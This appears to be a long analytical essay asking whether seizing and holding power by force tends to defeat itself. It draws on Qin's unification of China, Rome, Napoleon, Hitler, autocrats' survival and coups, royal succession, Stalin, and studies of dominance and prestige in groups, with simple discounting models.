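Qin, a state on the western edge of the Chinese world, eventually brought the whole system under one ruler. Hui finds that five other states had risen towards dominance over the previous three and a half centuries or so, one of them twice, and that rivals, overexpansion or internal splits stopped all six attempts. A system can therefore be likely to end up under one ruler even if any given state that tries to dominate it will probably fail. For example, if each of seven bids had an independent one-in-seven chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (6/7)⁷, or about 66%.

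Qin was one of the weaker great powers in 356 BC, when its rulers began to replace nobles with officials chosen on merit, register every household, grant land to farmers, tax nearly everything above subsistence and conscript all men. Qin had started 7% of the wars involving great powers over the previous three centuries, and it started 54% of them from 356 to 221 BC.

Qin's leaders clearly expected others to combine against them. They took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next campaign. They also worked to keep their enemies apart. In 312 BC, Qin offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon an alliance with Qi, the other leading power. The king did so but received only six *li*. He attacked Qin in a rage and lost. When an alliance beat Qin in 247 BC, Qin bribed officials to spread a rumour that the allied commander wanted his own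 king's throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance broke up.

The other states made this easier by looking for quick gains of their own. Hui counts 95 wars involving great powers in this period, and in 27 of them Qin's six potential victims attacked each other. Qin started 51 wars and won 47 of them, and only eight of the 51 met with a joint response from allied states. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states together could no longer match it. In 236 BC the minister Li Si urged the king to stop advancing piecemeal and finish the conquest quickly, before the others could recover and form a new alliance. Qin conquered them one by one between 230 and 221 BC.

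This was a patient campaign against short-sighted opponents, the reverse of what the argument about narrow horizons would suggest. The failure came later, when the king, now the First Emperor, had no rival states left and pushed outwards on several frontiers at once. The expansion required taxes and forced labour so heavy that his subjects had little to lose by rebelling. Revolts spread after his death, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC, fifteen years after unification.

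The emperor died in power, so if he cared only about his own lifetime, he had nothing to regret. But the historian Sima Qian, writing about a century later, reports that he planned for his successors to be numbered down to the ten-thousandth generation. The dynasty ended with its third ruler. If the emperor did want it to last, he would probably have done better to burden his subjects less. The Han dynasty then rebuilt the empire with the administrative system that Qin had created, so the concentrated power outlasted the Qin ruling family.

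### Rome

Rome dominated the Mediterranean for roughly six centuries, although its commanders had strong reasons to think in the short term. Under the Republic, two consuls shared the highest command for a single year. A victory in that year could secure a consul's reputation for life, while his successors had to deal with the consequences.

Rome's treatment of defeated cities in Italy helped make these victories last. Rome usually let them run their own affairs and demanded soldiers instead of regular tribute. The soldiers shared in the plunder of the next war. Each conquest therefore added to the army, and former enemies gained something from Rome's further success.

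Others did combine against Rome. Samnites, Gauls and their Italian allies fought it together in 295 BC and lost. Rome faced its most serious test in 218 BC, when the Carthaginian general Hannibal invaded Italy, hoping that Rome's allies would desert. At Cannae in 216 BC his army killed perhaps 50,000 Roman and allied soldiers in a day, and much of southern Italy joined him. But most of the allies in central Italy stayed loyal, and Rome kept raising new armies until Carthage made peace in 201 BC.

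At about the same time, Pergamum, Rhodes and Athens asked Rome to protect them from the king of Macedon. Rome defeated him, and within about fifty years it controlled Greece as well. These cities acted as threatened states should under balance-of-power theory, and they helped a stronger power dominate them.

Rome also used terror, destroying Carthage and Corinth in 146 BC. It shared power reluctantly, and its Italian allies had to go to war in 91 BC before most of them received citizenship. But in AD 212 an emperor extended citizenship to nearly all free people in the empire. Unlike the strongest player's partners in the coalition models, Rome's allies had some grounds to expect a lasting place, which may be one reason more of them didn't leave after Cannae.

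### Napoleon

According to Hui, the rulers who tried to dominate Europe had narrow horizons for most of the three centuries before Napoleon. The kings of France and their Habsburg rivals hired mercenaries, borrowed against future taxes and sold public offices. These measures raised men or money for the current campaign but left less for later ones. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, lenders took over the collection of taxes, and officials who had bought their posts pocketed public money. Neither side could defeat the other completely. Qin had put the equivalent effort into building an administration that could tax and recruit directly.

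The French Revolution ended many of these arrangements and introduced mass conscription. Napoleon, who took power in 1799, used the new army to fight the continental powers one or two at a time. Britain belonged to every coalition in the table.

| Coalition | Main continental opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Third (1805) | Austria, Russia | Napoleon won at Austerlitz |
| Fourth (1806–07) | Prussia, Russia | Napoleon won at Jena and Friedland |
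| Fifth (1809) | Austria | Napoleon won at Wagram |
| Sixth (1813–14) | Austria, Prussia, Russia | Napoleon lost at Leipzig and abdicated |
| Seventh (1815) | Austria, Prussia, Russia | Napoleon lost at Waterloo |

Austria, Prussia and Russia did not all fight Napoleon at the same time until 1813. His invasion of Russia in 1812 brought them together. His allies, including Austria and Prussia, supplied half of the about 600,000 soldiers he took. After he lost that army, Austria and Prussia changed sides.

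Hui contrasts this with Qin, which raised 600,000 men from its own population for its final war against Chu. Because Qin didn't need allies, it could slaughter defeated armies so that the losers never recovered. Napoleon needed the states he defeated as allies in later wars, so Prussia and Austria kept enough strength to rebuild. His methods were also new and alarming, whereas Qin's had looked familiar for decades. Britain also had the money to pay his allies to desert him. The political scientist John Vasquez argues that overexpansion, rather than balancing, defeated Napoleon. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole continent must eventually attack neutrals and allies, so the important choice is when and how.

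In November 1813, after Napoleon's defeat at Leipzig, the allies offered terms that would have left France with its "natural frontiers" of the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees, more than it had held before the Revolution. He hesitated, and the offer lapsed. If the offer was sincere, which historians doubt, he lost a chance to keep a large part of what he had won. But he may have thought he couldn't keep his throne if he compromised, in which case insecurity had narrowed his horizon. According to the Austrian minister Metternich, Napoleon told him that born kings could lose twenty battles and return to their thrones, while his own rule would end on the day people stopped fearing him.

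### Nazi Germany

Hitler's early expansion met little effective resistance. He annexed Austria and the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia in 1938 without a war. Britain and France declared war when he invaded Poland in September 1939 but did little to help the Poles. In 1940 Germany took Denmark, Norway and the Low Countries, and defeated France in six weeks. Smaller states mostly tried to stay neutral, and the Soviet Union had agreed to divide Poland with Germany.

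By the end of 1941 Germany was at war with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. Hitler had attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. Germany lost because its opponents had more resources. In 1944 Germany built about 40,000 aircraft, while its three main opponents built about 160,000.

Hitler had foreseen part of this. According to notes of a meeting in November 1937, he told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 because other countries would have caught up in armaments by then. But he badly misjudged how his opponents would respond, expecting Britain to make peace after the fall of France, and the Soviet Union to collapse within months.

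A ruler who only wanted a larger and stronger Germany would have done far better to stop in 1938. But Hitler wanted to conquer an empire in the east and remake its population, and stopping would have meant giving that up. Before losing the war, his regime also carried out part of what it had set out to do by murdering about six million Jews.

### Why states overreach

The political scientist Jack Snyder offers an explanation of such disasters in *Myths of Empire* (1991). Expansion abroad often benefits a few groups, such as arms makers, officers and colonial investors, while everyone shares the cost. Each group may be too weak to get its way alone, so the groups support each other's projects. In Germany before 1914, industrialists and the navy got a battle fleet, which antagonised Britain, and landowners got grain tariffs, which antagonised Russia. Germany made more enemies than any one of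 these groups had wanted.

A state can act as if it had a narrow horizon even when the groups that shape its policy have not miscalculated. Suppose a country has ten equal groups, and each has a project abroad that is worth 4 to itself but will later cost the country 10, or 1 per group. If three groups back each other's projects, each of them gains 4 − 3 = 1, but the other seven lose 3 each and the country as a whole loses 18. Impatience makes the problem worse. Groups that count later costs in full would gain nothing from a deal covering four projects. If they discount those costs by half (δ = 0.5), even a deal covering seven projects is worth 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 to each member, although the country loses 42 when later costs are counted in full.

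Snyder argues that these groups try to win over the public by presenting expansion as a way to gain security. They claim that conquest pays for itself, that enemies are both dangerous and easy to beat, that threats will win friends, and that the chance to act will soon pass. After years of repetition, leaders may come to believe these claims, and then they can't easily turn back.

Mearsheimer sees many of the same decisions as reasonable gambles. German leaders in 1914 expected Russia's growing army to overtake theirs within a few years. In 1941 Japan faced an oil embargo and had reserves for about two years, so it had to choose between giving up its conquests in China and fighting while it still could. If an agent's position is getting worse, a bet with poor odds may be its best option. Some of these bets came fairly close to succeeding. Germany defeated Russia in 1917, and Hui thinks Napoleon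 was close to dominating Europe in 1810.

The disagreement depends on why the opportunity was closing. The United States imposed the oil embargo after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Britain and Russia had drawn closer partly because they feared Germany. Each gamble may therefore have been reasonable given the trouble that earlier ones had caused, as in Parfit's intertemporal dilemma. Mearsheimer can be right about the last decision even if Snyder is right about the policy as a whole.

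### Problems with the evidence

People remember spectacular failures better than quiet successes. Napoleon and Hitler are standard examples of overreach, but a state that permanently absorbs its neighbours comes to be seen as an ordinary country. The United States took most of its territory from Native nations and Mexico while the European powers did little to stop it, and few people count this as a bid for dominance. But people also forget would-be conquerors who failed early, so we can't use famous cases to estimate what proportion of bids succeed.

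Winners also shape the historical record. Sima Qian complains that Qin burned the histories of the states it conquered, leaving him little but Qin's own annals for the period. Much of what survives about the diplomacy, including the story of the 600 *li*, comes from later accounts that probably embellished events. We know less than these stories suggest about what Qin's victims foresaw or why they failed to unite.

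Motives are even harder to establish. A state that wants security and a state that wants power for its own sake may conquer the same neighbour and give the same defensive reasons. One possible test is whether the state stops expanding once it is safe. The First Emperor kept expanding after beating every rival, which might suggest that he wanted more than security, but he may have feared the peoples beyond his northern frontier. Hitler wanted power partly to carry out a racial programme, and Rome's consuls wanted glory at home. None of them is a clear example of an agent that wanted only power.

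## How long do rulers who take power by force keep it, and why?

A ruler needs soldiers, officials and political allies to guard the palace, collect taxes and patrol the border, and any of them could refuse, do the work badly or help someone else into office. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) note in *Delivering Stability* that almost all autocrats have to share power with such people once the state outgrows the ruler's household. The Roman emperor Pertinax threatened to impose stricter rules on his soldiers in AD 193, and they killed him 86 days into his reign, according to Courthouse News.

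Ordinary subjects are usually less dangerous to a ruler. Each has reason to leave the risks of a revolt to others, so people may put up with a ruler whom nearly all of them want gone. The economist Olson (1993) concludes in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that determined autocrats can survive even when they make their people suffer terribly. A ruler's survival therefore depends mostly on the people with weapons and offices, whom the ruler has to pay.

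### Plunder and taxes

In China in the 1920s, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily, but most of them apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated. Olson's explanation was that a roving bandit takes what he can carry and leaves, while a stationary bandit robs the same people every year, so he gains from leaving them enough to go on producing and from keeping other thieves away.

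Suppose a district grows a harvest worth 100 every year. A bandit who seizes all of it gets 100, but the farmers then starve or flee, and nobody plants again. If he takes 30 a year instead, his takings are worth

30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30/(1−δ).

A bandit gains more from plunder than from taxing only if the taxes are worth less than 100 to him in total, which requires a discount factor δ below 0.7, or an effective horizon shorter than about three and a third years. If his δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300, and he might spend part of the money on roads or irrigation because he collects 30% of whatever they add to the harvest.

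The same reasoning applies to rulers who expect to lose power soon. According to Olson, such a ruler gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it will yield in the time he has left, and by refusing to repay loans and printing money. If he has a δ of 0.95 but faces a yearly chance h of being overthrown, he weighs next year's taxes at 0.95(1−h), which falls below 0.7 once h exceeds about 26%. Plunder then leaves him with no income to pay his soldiers the following year, which makes his overthrow even more likely. A narrow horizon does cause rulers to lose power in this way, but their horizon is narrow because their rule was already insecure.

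Distrust can have the same effect. No judge can hold an absolute ruler to a promise not to confiscate, so his subjects have to guess whether he will keep it. Suppose they expect a seizure and plant less, so that from next year the tax brings in only 20. Taxing is then worth 30 + 20δ/(1−δ), and the ruler prefers it only if his δ is at least 0.78. A ruler with δ = 0.75 would therefore do what his subjects expected. He would tax people who trusted him, because that is worth 120 to him, and rob people who didn't, because taxing them is worth only 90.

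Where many bandits roam the same country, none gains by sparing a village that the next bandit will rob. As in a prisoner's dilemma, they all end up worse off, with little left to steal. A bandit strong enough to drive out the rest can avoid this outcome, and Olson thinks most large states began this way.

Olson's theory explains why secure rulers protect production, but it assumes that they want revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts this assumption in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), citing Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who did not behave like profit-maximisers. Both had long horizons and firm control, yet their policies caused famines that killed millions. A long horizon protects subjects only to the extent that the ruler's goals depend on their welfare. Olson himself remarks that autocrats harm their societies most through their desire for military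 power, prestige and territory.

### How allies restrain a ruler

A ruler who settles down to tax people has to share the proceeds with those who keep him in office. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) models this bargain. The ruler promises his allies a share of the benefits of governing. If he breaks the promise, they can punish him only by rebelling in favour of a challenger, and the rebellion may fail.

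Suppose governing is worth 1 a year and the ruler has promised his allies 0.4 of it. If he keeps everything for himself one year, they rebel, and the rebellion succeeds with probability φ. If it fails, he replaces the rebels and the old bargain resumes. Keeping his word is the better choice if

δ ≥ 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6φ).

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds (φ) | δ needed for the ruler to keep his word | Effective horizon in years |
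|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 7.7 |
| 2% | 0.97 | 34 |

A strong threat restrains even fairly impatient rulers, while a weak one restrains only those who care a great deal about the distant future. A ruler who faces no threat always does better by cheating.

The more power a ruler holds personally, the harder it is for his allies to remove him. Suppose governing takes 60% of the country's power. A ruler with 10% needs allies who hold another 50%, and two fifths of them could replace him by joining the people he left out. A ruler with 30% needs allies with only 30%, and two thirds of them would have to defect. The stronger ruler also has fewer allies to pay, so he has less to gain from cheating them. Boix and Svolik acknowledge that gaining power could therefore make a ruler either more or less honest overall, but they expect power-sharing to collapse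 once he is strong enough for the threat of removal to fade.

Secrecy makes the bargain more fragile. If the ruler announces a bad year and pays nothing, the allies can't tell whether he is lying, so they have to consider rebelling every time. If one year in five is bad, the allies rebel each time, and half of rebellions succeed, even a completely honest ruler has a 10% chance of losing power each year and a 65% chance over ten years. Councils and parties that meet regularly and see the accounts can remove this danger. Boix and Svolik find that dictators with such institutions stay in office longer and survive economic downturns better.

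Mexico shows how large the difference can be. It had over 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence, roughly one every nine months. In 1929 its leaders founded a ruling party, and from the 1930s each president handed over power peacefully after six years. An ambitious politician could now expect to get a turn in high office by waiting instead of fighting. In *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* (2008), the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni argues that such a deal is credible only if the party really controls who gets office and people expect the party to last.

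### How a ruler escapes restraint

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* analyses dictators who use their position to gain power at their allies' expense, while the allies try to deter them by threatening a coup. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while that threat is credible, and established once the dictator has become too strong for it to matter.

Suppose an ally receives 10 a year, and every year the ruler cuts this by 1 and uses the money to protect himself. A coup has an 80% chance of success in the first year, and the chance falls by 10 percentage points each year. A successful coup restores the full 10 a year for good, and a failed one leaves the ally with nothing. In the first year, rebelling is worth 8 a year on average, while accepting the cut brings 9, so an ally who looks only at the present year accepts. The next year the choice is between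 7 and 8, and the ally accepts again. By the ninth year a coup has no chance, and in the tenth the ally gets nothing. Allies with a δ above 0.5 would rebel at the first cut, because they would also count the losses to come.

In this example, the ruler wins by being more patient than his allies. If he tried to take all 10 in the first year, even allies who ignored the future would rebel. Real allies also have to coordinate in secret, and they may not know until late whether a new appointment or a colleague's dismissal is part of a plan.

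### Guards who can turn around

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reviews several models of this dilemma. Rulers who rely on the military to suppress protest give officers the means to demand concessions or take over, and capable lieutenants can also betray them. In 2023, the commanders of the presidential guards in Niger and Gabon removed the presidents they were supposed to protect.

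Suppose a ruler with a small army faces a 20% chance of a successful revolt each year and no danger of a coup. A larger army reduces the chance of revolt to 5% but brings a 10% chance of a coup, so his total risk of losing power falls to 14.5%. If an even larger army reduced the chance of revolt to 1% but raised the chance of a coup to 20%, his total risk would be slightly higher than with the small army.

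Many rulers try to escape the dilemma by splitting their forces into rival units that watch each other. Saddam Hussein kept several layers of guards in Iraq, and no coup removed him in 24 years as president. But dividing forces to prevent them from cooperating in a coup also makes it harder for them to cooperate against an invader, and his forces collapsed within weeks when the United States attacked in 2003.

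### How rulers have lost power

Svolik compiled data on how authoritarian leaders lost office between 1946 and 2008. Gehlbach and colleagues report that about two thirds of these leadership changes broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. Members of the ruling elite carried out more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes, which fits the view that dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from popular uprisings.

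The median leader in these data served about three and a half years, although the longest reign was nearly fifty. A constant yearly risk of losing power of about 18% would produce the same median. By the harvest example, a ruler facing that risk should still prefer taxes to plunder unless he is at least moderately impatient, with a δ of his own below about 0.85. The data include leaders who inherited power or rose through a party, so they don't show how long those who seized it can expect to last.

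Leaders who take power in a coup are at risk from their fellow officers, who have just seen how it is done. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that plotters respond strongly to their expected chance of success, and that military regimes are especially vulnerable. In Burkina Faso, Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in January 2022 and lost it to another officer eight months later. In Sudan, the two generals behind the coup of October 2021 were at war with each other by April 2023. But Assimi Goïta, who took power in Mali in August 2020, was still in charge five years later. We can't yet say how long recent coup leaders last on average, because some are still in power and counting only those who have fallen would underestimate the average.

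The record of Roman emperors is longer and covers complete careers. The engineer Joseph Saleh studied the 69 rulers of the unified empire from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in AD 395. Georgia Tech (2020) reports that 62% of them died violently. Saleh used methods for analyzing failures in machine parts to estimate how an emperor's risk of violent death changed over his reign. The risk was highest in the first year, fell over the next seven, and rose again after about twelve. The ancient sources often disagree about causes of death, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

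Some emperors who got through the early years had probably made themselves safer by replacing commanders and rewarding loyal troops. But the average risk would fall even if nobody's position improved, because the most vulnerable emperors would tend to die first. Suppose half of all new emperors face a 50% risk of death each year and the other half 5%. The average risk in the first year is 27.5%. After five years nearly all the vulnerable emperors are dead, and the average risk among the survivors is under 7%. A long reign may therefore show that a ruler started from a strong position, whether or not he planned well afterwards.

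### Heirs who can afford to wait

As a ruler ages, his allies grow more impatient, because he can't reward them after his death. If he names a successor, they know whom to support, but the successor now has a reason to get rid of him. Kokkonen and Sundell used data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 to test how succession rules affect these dangers. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic rivals killed him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

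| | Eldest son inherits | Elites elect the monarch | Eldest brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Kokkonen and Sundell found that the risk of deposition was about 63% lower under inheritance by the eldest son than under election, after allowing for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. It was about two thirds lower when they compared only different periods within the same countries. These results make it less likely that kings under this rule lasted longer only because they were already strong enough to impose it. A later book on 27 of these monarchies, described in Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, links the rule to fewer coups and fewer civil wars over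 the succession.

Kokkonen and Sundell think the age gap explains part of the effect, since a young heir has time to wait. Imagine a king of 42 in a world where everyone dies at 60. His son of 20 can wait 18 years and then reign for 22, or attempt a coup and reign for 40 if it succeeds. If failure means death, the son should try only if his chance of success is above 55%. A brother of 32 would reign for only 10 years if he waited and for 28 after a successful coup, so a 36% chance is enough for him.

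These figures assume that the heirs don't discount the future. A safe succession depends on heirs who are patient as well as young. If both heirs have a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 a year, the son needs only a 14% chance of success and the brother 10%, so the age gap hardly protects the king.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the rule. Monarchs succeeded by a brother were about four to six times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by a son. But people who overthrow a king rarely give the throne to his son, so the deposition may explain the choice of successor rather than the other way around.

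Inheritance by the eldest son also had drawbacks. It sometimes gave the throne to a child or a fool, and at first it seems to have made foreign enemies more likely to depose a monarch. Kokkonen and Sundell estimate that this second drawback became an advantage only after 200 to 300 years. Of the 19 states that used the rule throughout, ten were still independent at the end of the period, and only one of the others fell to conquest. None of the 11 states that kept to election or inheritance by brothers survived.

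### Robespierre, Beria and Stalin

Terror against colleagues has destroyed some leaders and secured the position of others. In June 1794 the French revolutionary Maximilien Robespierre backed a law that let the Revolutionary Tribunal convict people without witnesses or defence lawyers. The tribunal sent about 1,400 people in Paris to the guillotine in the next seven weeks. On 26 July Robespierre told the National Convention, the governing assembly, that some of its members were conspirators. He refused to name them, so any deputy with a reason to worry could imagine he was one of those accused. The next day the deputies shouted Robespierre down and ordered his arrest, and he was guillotined on 28 July.

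Robespierre had threatened too many people at once and given them a night to organise. He commanded no army and depended on the Convention's votes, so he could not carry out the threat without the people he was threatening. If he had named three deputies, the others might have given them up with relief, as they had given up earlier victims.

Lavrenty Beria looked strong when Stalin died in March 1953, because he controlled the Soviet political police and knew a great deal about his colleagues' crimes. They feared that he would use both against them, so on 26 June they confronted him at a meeting and had army officers arrest him. A court sentenced him to death that December. Beria doesn't seem to have provoked his colleagues with a rash bid for power. In the months before his arrest he had released many prisoners and proposed other reforms, perhaps to win support.

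Stalin killed far more of his colleagues than Robespierre did, but he died in office. When he became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, he was one of several leaders, and others were better known. He used the post to fill the party with people who owed him their jobs. He sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on Bukharin in 1929. *And Then There Was One!* (Svolik, 2012) describes this as a gradual defeat of actual and potential rivals. The mass killing of senior communists came later. Nikita Khrushchev said in a 1956 speech that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934.

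Boix and Svolik describe the Politburo, the party's leading committee, as a working collective leadership until the purges of 1936–38. After that, Stalin made the main decisions with four to eight people he chose, often late at night and without a record. The formal rules hardly changed, but they no longer restrained him because the Politburo's members could no longer remove him.

Differences in foresight explain part of the contrast. Stalin divided his opponents and confronted them one at a time, while Robespierre alarmed a whole assembly in one speech. But Stalin could also act on his threats. By 1937 he controlled the police, the party's appointments and the flow of information, and his colleagues couldn't safely discuss him with each other. His earlier patience had helped him gain this control, so the effects of foresight and control are hard to separate.

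Changes during Stalin's rule help a little to separate the effect of his position from that of his character, because his position changed while his character presumably did not. The Second World War forced him to give his associates more independence, and he attacked several of them as soon as it ended. When his health declined and he spent more time away from Moscow, his associates began to work as a committee again. They met without him 39 times in 1950, 38 times in 1951 and 42 times in 1952, with regular procedures and agendas. Boix and Svolik take this as evidence that the balance of power determined how the leadership worked.

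A strong position also helps explain why Beria fell and Stalin did not. Gehlbach and colleagues apply the coalition model to both men, assigning strengths of 20 to Stalin, 10 to Beria, and 3, 4 and 5 to three colleagues. Together, Beria and the three colleagues could have removed Stalin, but the three would then have removed Beria, so he had reason to protect Stalin. The numbers only illustrate the argument, since nobody measured the men's strengths.

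Life at the top of a dictatorship is not always this deadly. Gill (2023), in *Stalin and Mao Dictators and Leaders*, argues that scholars have exaggerated how ruthlessly the leaders of such regimes compete because they overlook the structure leadership groups usually have. After Khrushchev's colleagues failed to remove him in 1957, he demoted the plotters but let them live. His colleagues succeeded in 1964 and let him retire on a pension. A leader who expects to survive defeat has less reason to kill potential rivals, who then have less reason to strike first.

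### Is imposed unity fragile?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a more general reason to doubt that rule by force lasts. Ngo calls a group coherent if its members act as though they shared one set of goals, and well-founded if conflicts between its parts do not create further conflicts inside those parts. A leader can produce coherence by suppressing dissent, but Ngo argues that such unity is much less robust than unity the members themselves want.

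North Korea is Ngo's main example. Its society follows the government, which follows one man, and nobody dissents in public. Ngo expects that the dissent has moved to places the state can't easily see, such as families and private thoughts, and takes the size of the control apparatus as a sign of how much dissent there is to suppress. If that apparatus ever broke, the country's unity would collapse.

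North Korea's regime has ruled since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union lasted. Power has passed from father to son twice, and the regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. Kim Jong Un had his powerful uncle executed in 2013, and no coup followed. Repression alone doesn't explain the regime's survival, since Chinese troops saved the state in 1950 and foreign aid has supported it since. Still, if the Kim family's goal was to stay in power, it is hard to name an available alternative that would clearly have served it better. The comparison with South Korea suggests that the family has failed badly if it wanted a prosperous and powerful Korea.

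Ngo could reply that holding power for a long time doesn't make it robust, because it can still collapse suddenly. Nicolae Ceaușescu had led Romania for 24 years when protests broke out in Timișoara in December 1989. He fled the capital six days later, after the army changed sides.

Gehlbach and colleagues review research that explains how this can happen. When people hide their opinions, nobody knows how many others oppose the regime, and a small protest can reveal it. Suppose there are a hundred citizens. One will protest alone, a second will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on. All hundred then end up protesting. If the second citizen waits for two others instead of one, only the first citizen protests. An outside observer would have seen almost no difference between the two cases beforehand. In a related model, repression makes protest rarer but more likely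 to succeed when it occurs, because people who protest despite the danger show how strongly they oppose the regime.

So Ngo may be right about how such regimes end but wrong that they end soon. The essay also allows that repression makes sense when one big loss would be fatal, because it narrows the range of outcomes even if it makes the average worse. Dictators are often in this situation. A more open government might make the country richer and the regime more popular, but a ruler who would not survive losing power has reason not to risk it, even if he plans far ahead.

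## Do ruthless people gain and keep rank in ordinary groups?

Most people who seek power want influence over an office, a project team or a village, where they can threaten others with little more than anger, humiliation or the loss of a favour. Psychologists who study such groups distinguish two ways of gaining rank, meaning influence over what the group does, though the same person can use both. People gain rank through dominance by making others afraid, and through prestige when others freely defer to them out of respect for their skill or knowledge. A manager who shouts down objections relies on dominance, while a colleague whom everyone consults because she understands the accounts relies on prestige.

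Dominance is closer to the kind of power-seeking that is supposed to be self-defeating. People can gain rank through fear at a first meeting, while respect usually takes longer to earn. But frightened people have a reason to resist once they get the chance. If the argument about narrow horizons applies to ordinary groups, dominance should bring rank early and then stop working.

### Influence among strangers

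*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) studied 191 Canadian students in 36 groups of strangers. Each student first privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and every member would earn $5 if it scored well. Afterwards, the students rated each other on statements such as "I am afraid of him/her" and "I respect and admire him/her".

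Students rated high in either dominance or prestige seemed influential to the rest of their group. The correlation with perceived influence was 0.68 for dominance and 0.57 for prestige, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The same people rated both the strategies and the influence, which could inflate these figures, so the researchers also measured how close the group's final ranking came to each student's private one. On this measure the correlation was only 0.17 for each strategy, which would account for about 3% of the differences between students. Prestigious students were much better liked, but dominant ones had about as much effect on the decision.

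The study's design favoured dominance in two ways. It ended after 20 minutes, so nobody had time to gossip about an intimidating member or organise against them. It also counted students as dominant only if others actually found them intimidating. A student who tried to frighten the group but only annoyed it would have scored low, so the results show the benefits of successful intimidation, which are greater than someone can expect from attempting it. Cheng and colleagues chose this measure deliberately, because in earlier experiments that found no benefit from dominance, participants had resisted the domineering actor or seen them only on video.

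### What happens over a term

Redhead, Cheng and colleagues (2019) gave groups more time to react in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, which followed 263 students at a North American university in 66 randomly assigned teams of three to five. Each team worked for a 16-week term on a project worth 30% of the course grade. In weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16, the students rated their teammates' dominance, prestige and rank. The questions about rank included whether a teammate led the group, had high status and was assertive.

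| | Prestige | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with rank in week 2 | 0.32 (0.20 to 0.43) | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) |
| Effect on later rank | 0.33 (0.05 to 0.66) | 0.12 (−0.09 to 0.38) |
| Correlation between average level and average rank | 0.78 (0.42 to 0.90) | −0.02 (−0.48 to 0.31) |

The brackets show the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' model. The first two rows measure different things, so the drop from 0.20 to 0.12 doesn't tell us how much the effect of dominance weakened.

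Redhead and colleagues conclude that only prestige raised rank over time, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The range for dominance includes both zero and 0.33, the estimate for prestige, and they report no direct test of whether the two effects differ. Elsewhere they call the result for dominance inconclusive. The last row suggests that intimidating students ranked no higher than others over the term as a whole, although the range is wide. Even if their early advantage disappeared, they would have ended up level with their teammates rather than below them.

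Students who gained rank went on to gain prestige, and this effect was larger than the effect of prestige on rank. Someone who took charge by intimidation in the second week might therefore have won respect by the tenth because they were in charge, but this doesn't seem to have happened much, since dominance and prestige were not noticeably correlated at any point in the term.

How much a loss of early influence matters depends on the horizon. Suppose intimidation gives a new member influence worth 4 at the first meeting and 2 at each later one, while being helpful gives 2 at first and 3 afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, intimidation is worth 4 + 2δ/(1−δ) and helpfulness 2 + 3δ/(1−δ), so helpfulness is better if δ is at least 0.67, an effective horizon of only three meetings. A consultant who will attend only one meeting might still do better to intimidate people.

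Dominance can persist after people get to know each other. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found both kinds of hierarchy in existing community groups. Neither prestige nor dominance was related to how much members knew about the task they were given, so respect does not reliably go to the people who know most.

### Fourteen years at work

In *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) used personality tests that people had taken as university or business students, and measured their power at work about 14 years later. Disagreeable people here are those who tend to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. In the first study, 457 people reported their influence, their control over subordinates and their place in the hierarchy. In the second, the researchers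 surveyed another 214 people and 540 of their coworkers.

Someone who was one standard deviation more disagreeable than average as a student had 0.045 standard deviations more power in the first study and 0.020 more in the second. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, and the data make an effect larger than about 0.15 in either direction unlikely. The figure for extraversion was about 0.25 in both studies. Disagreeable people did no better in workplaces with a combative culture.

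The second study suggests an explanation. Disagreeable people intimidated their coworkers more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and caring, which was associated with having less. The estimated effects were +0.11 and −0.16, so they roughly cancelled out. This explanation is less secure than the main result. The study measured behaviour and power at the same time, so some people may have become intimidating because they had power. Participants also supplied their coworkers' email addresses, and bullies may have left out the colleagues they had treated worst.

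The disagreeable people ended up with about as much power as anyone else. Their ruthlessness gave them no advantage, but that doesn't make it self-defeating. If power was all they wanted, it did them little harm on average. If their aggression raised their power and their coldness lowered it, they could have gained more by staying just as forceful but treating people better. Their coldness would then have been self-defeating, provided they were able to change it. Their ruthlessness may also have harmed their friendships or marriages, which the study did not measure.

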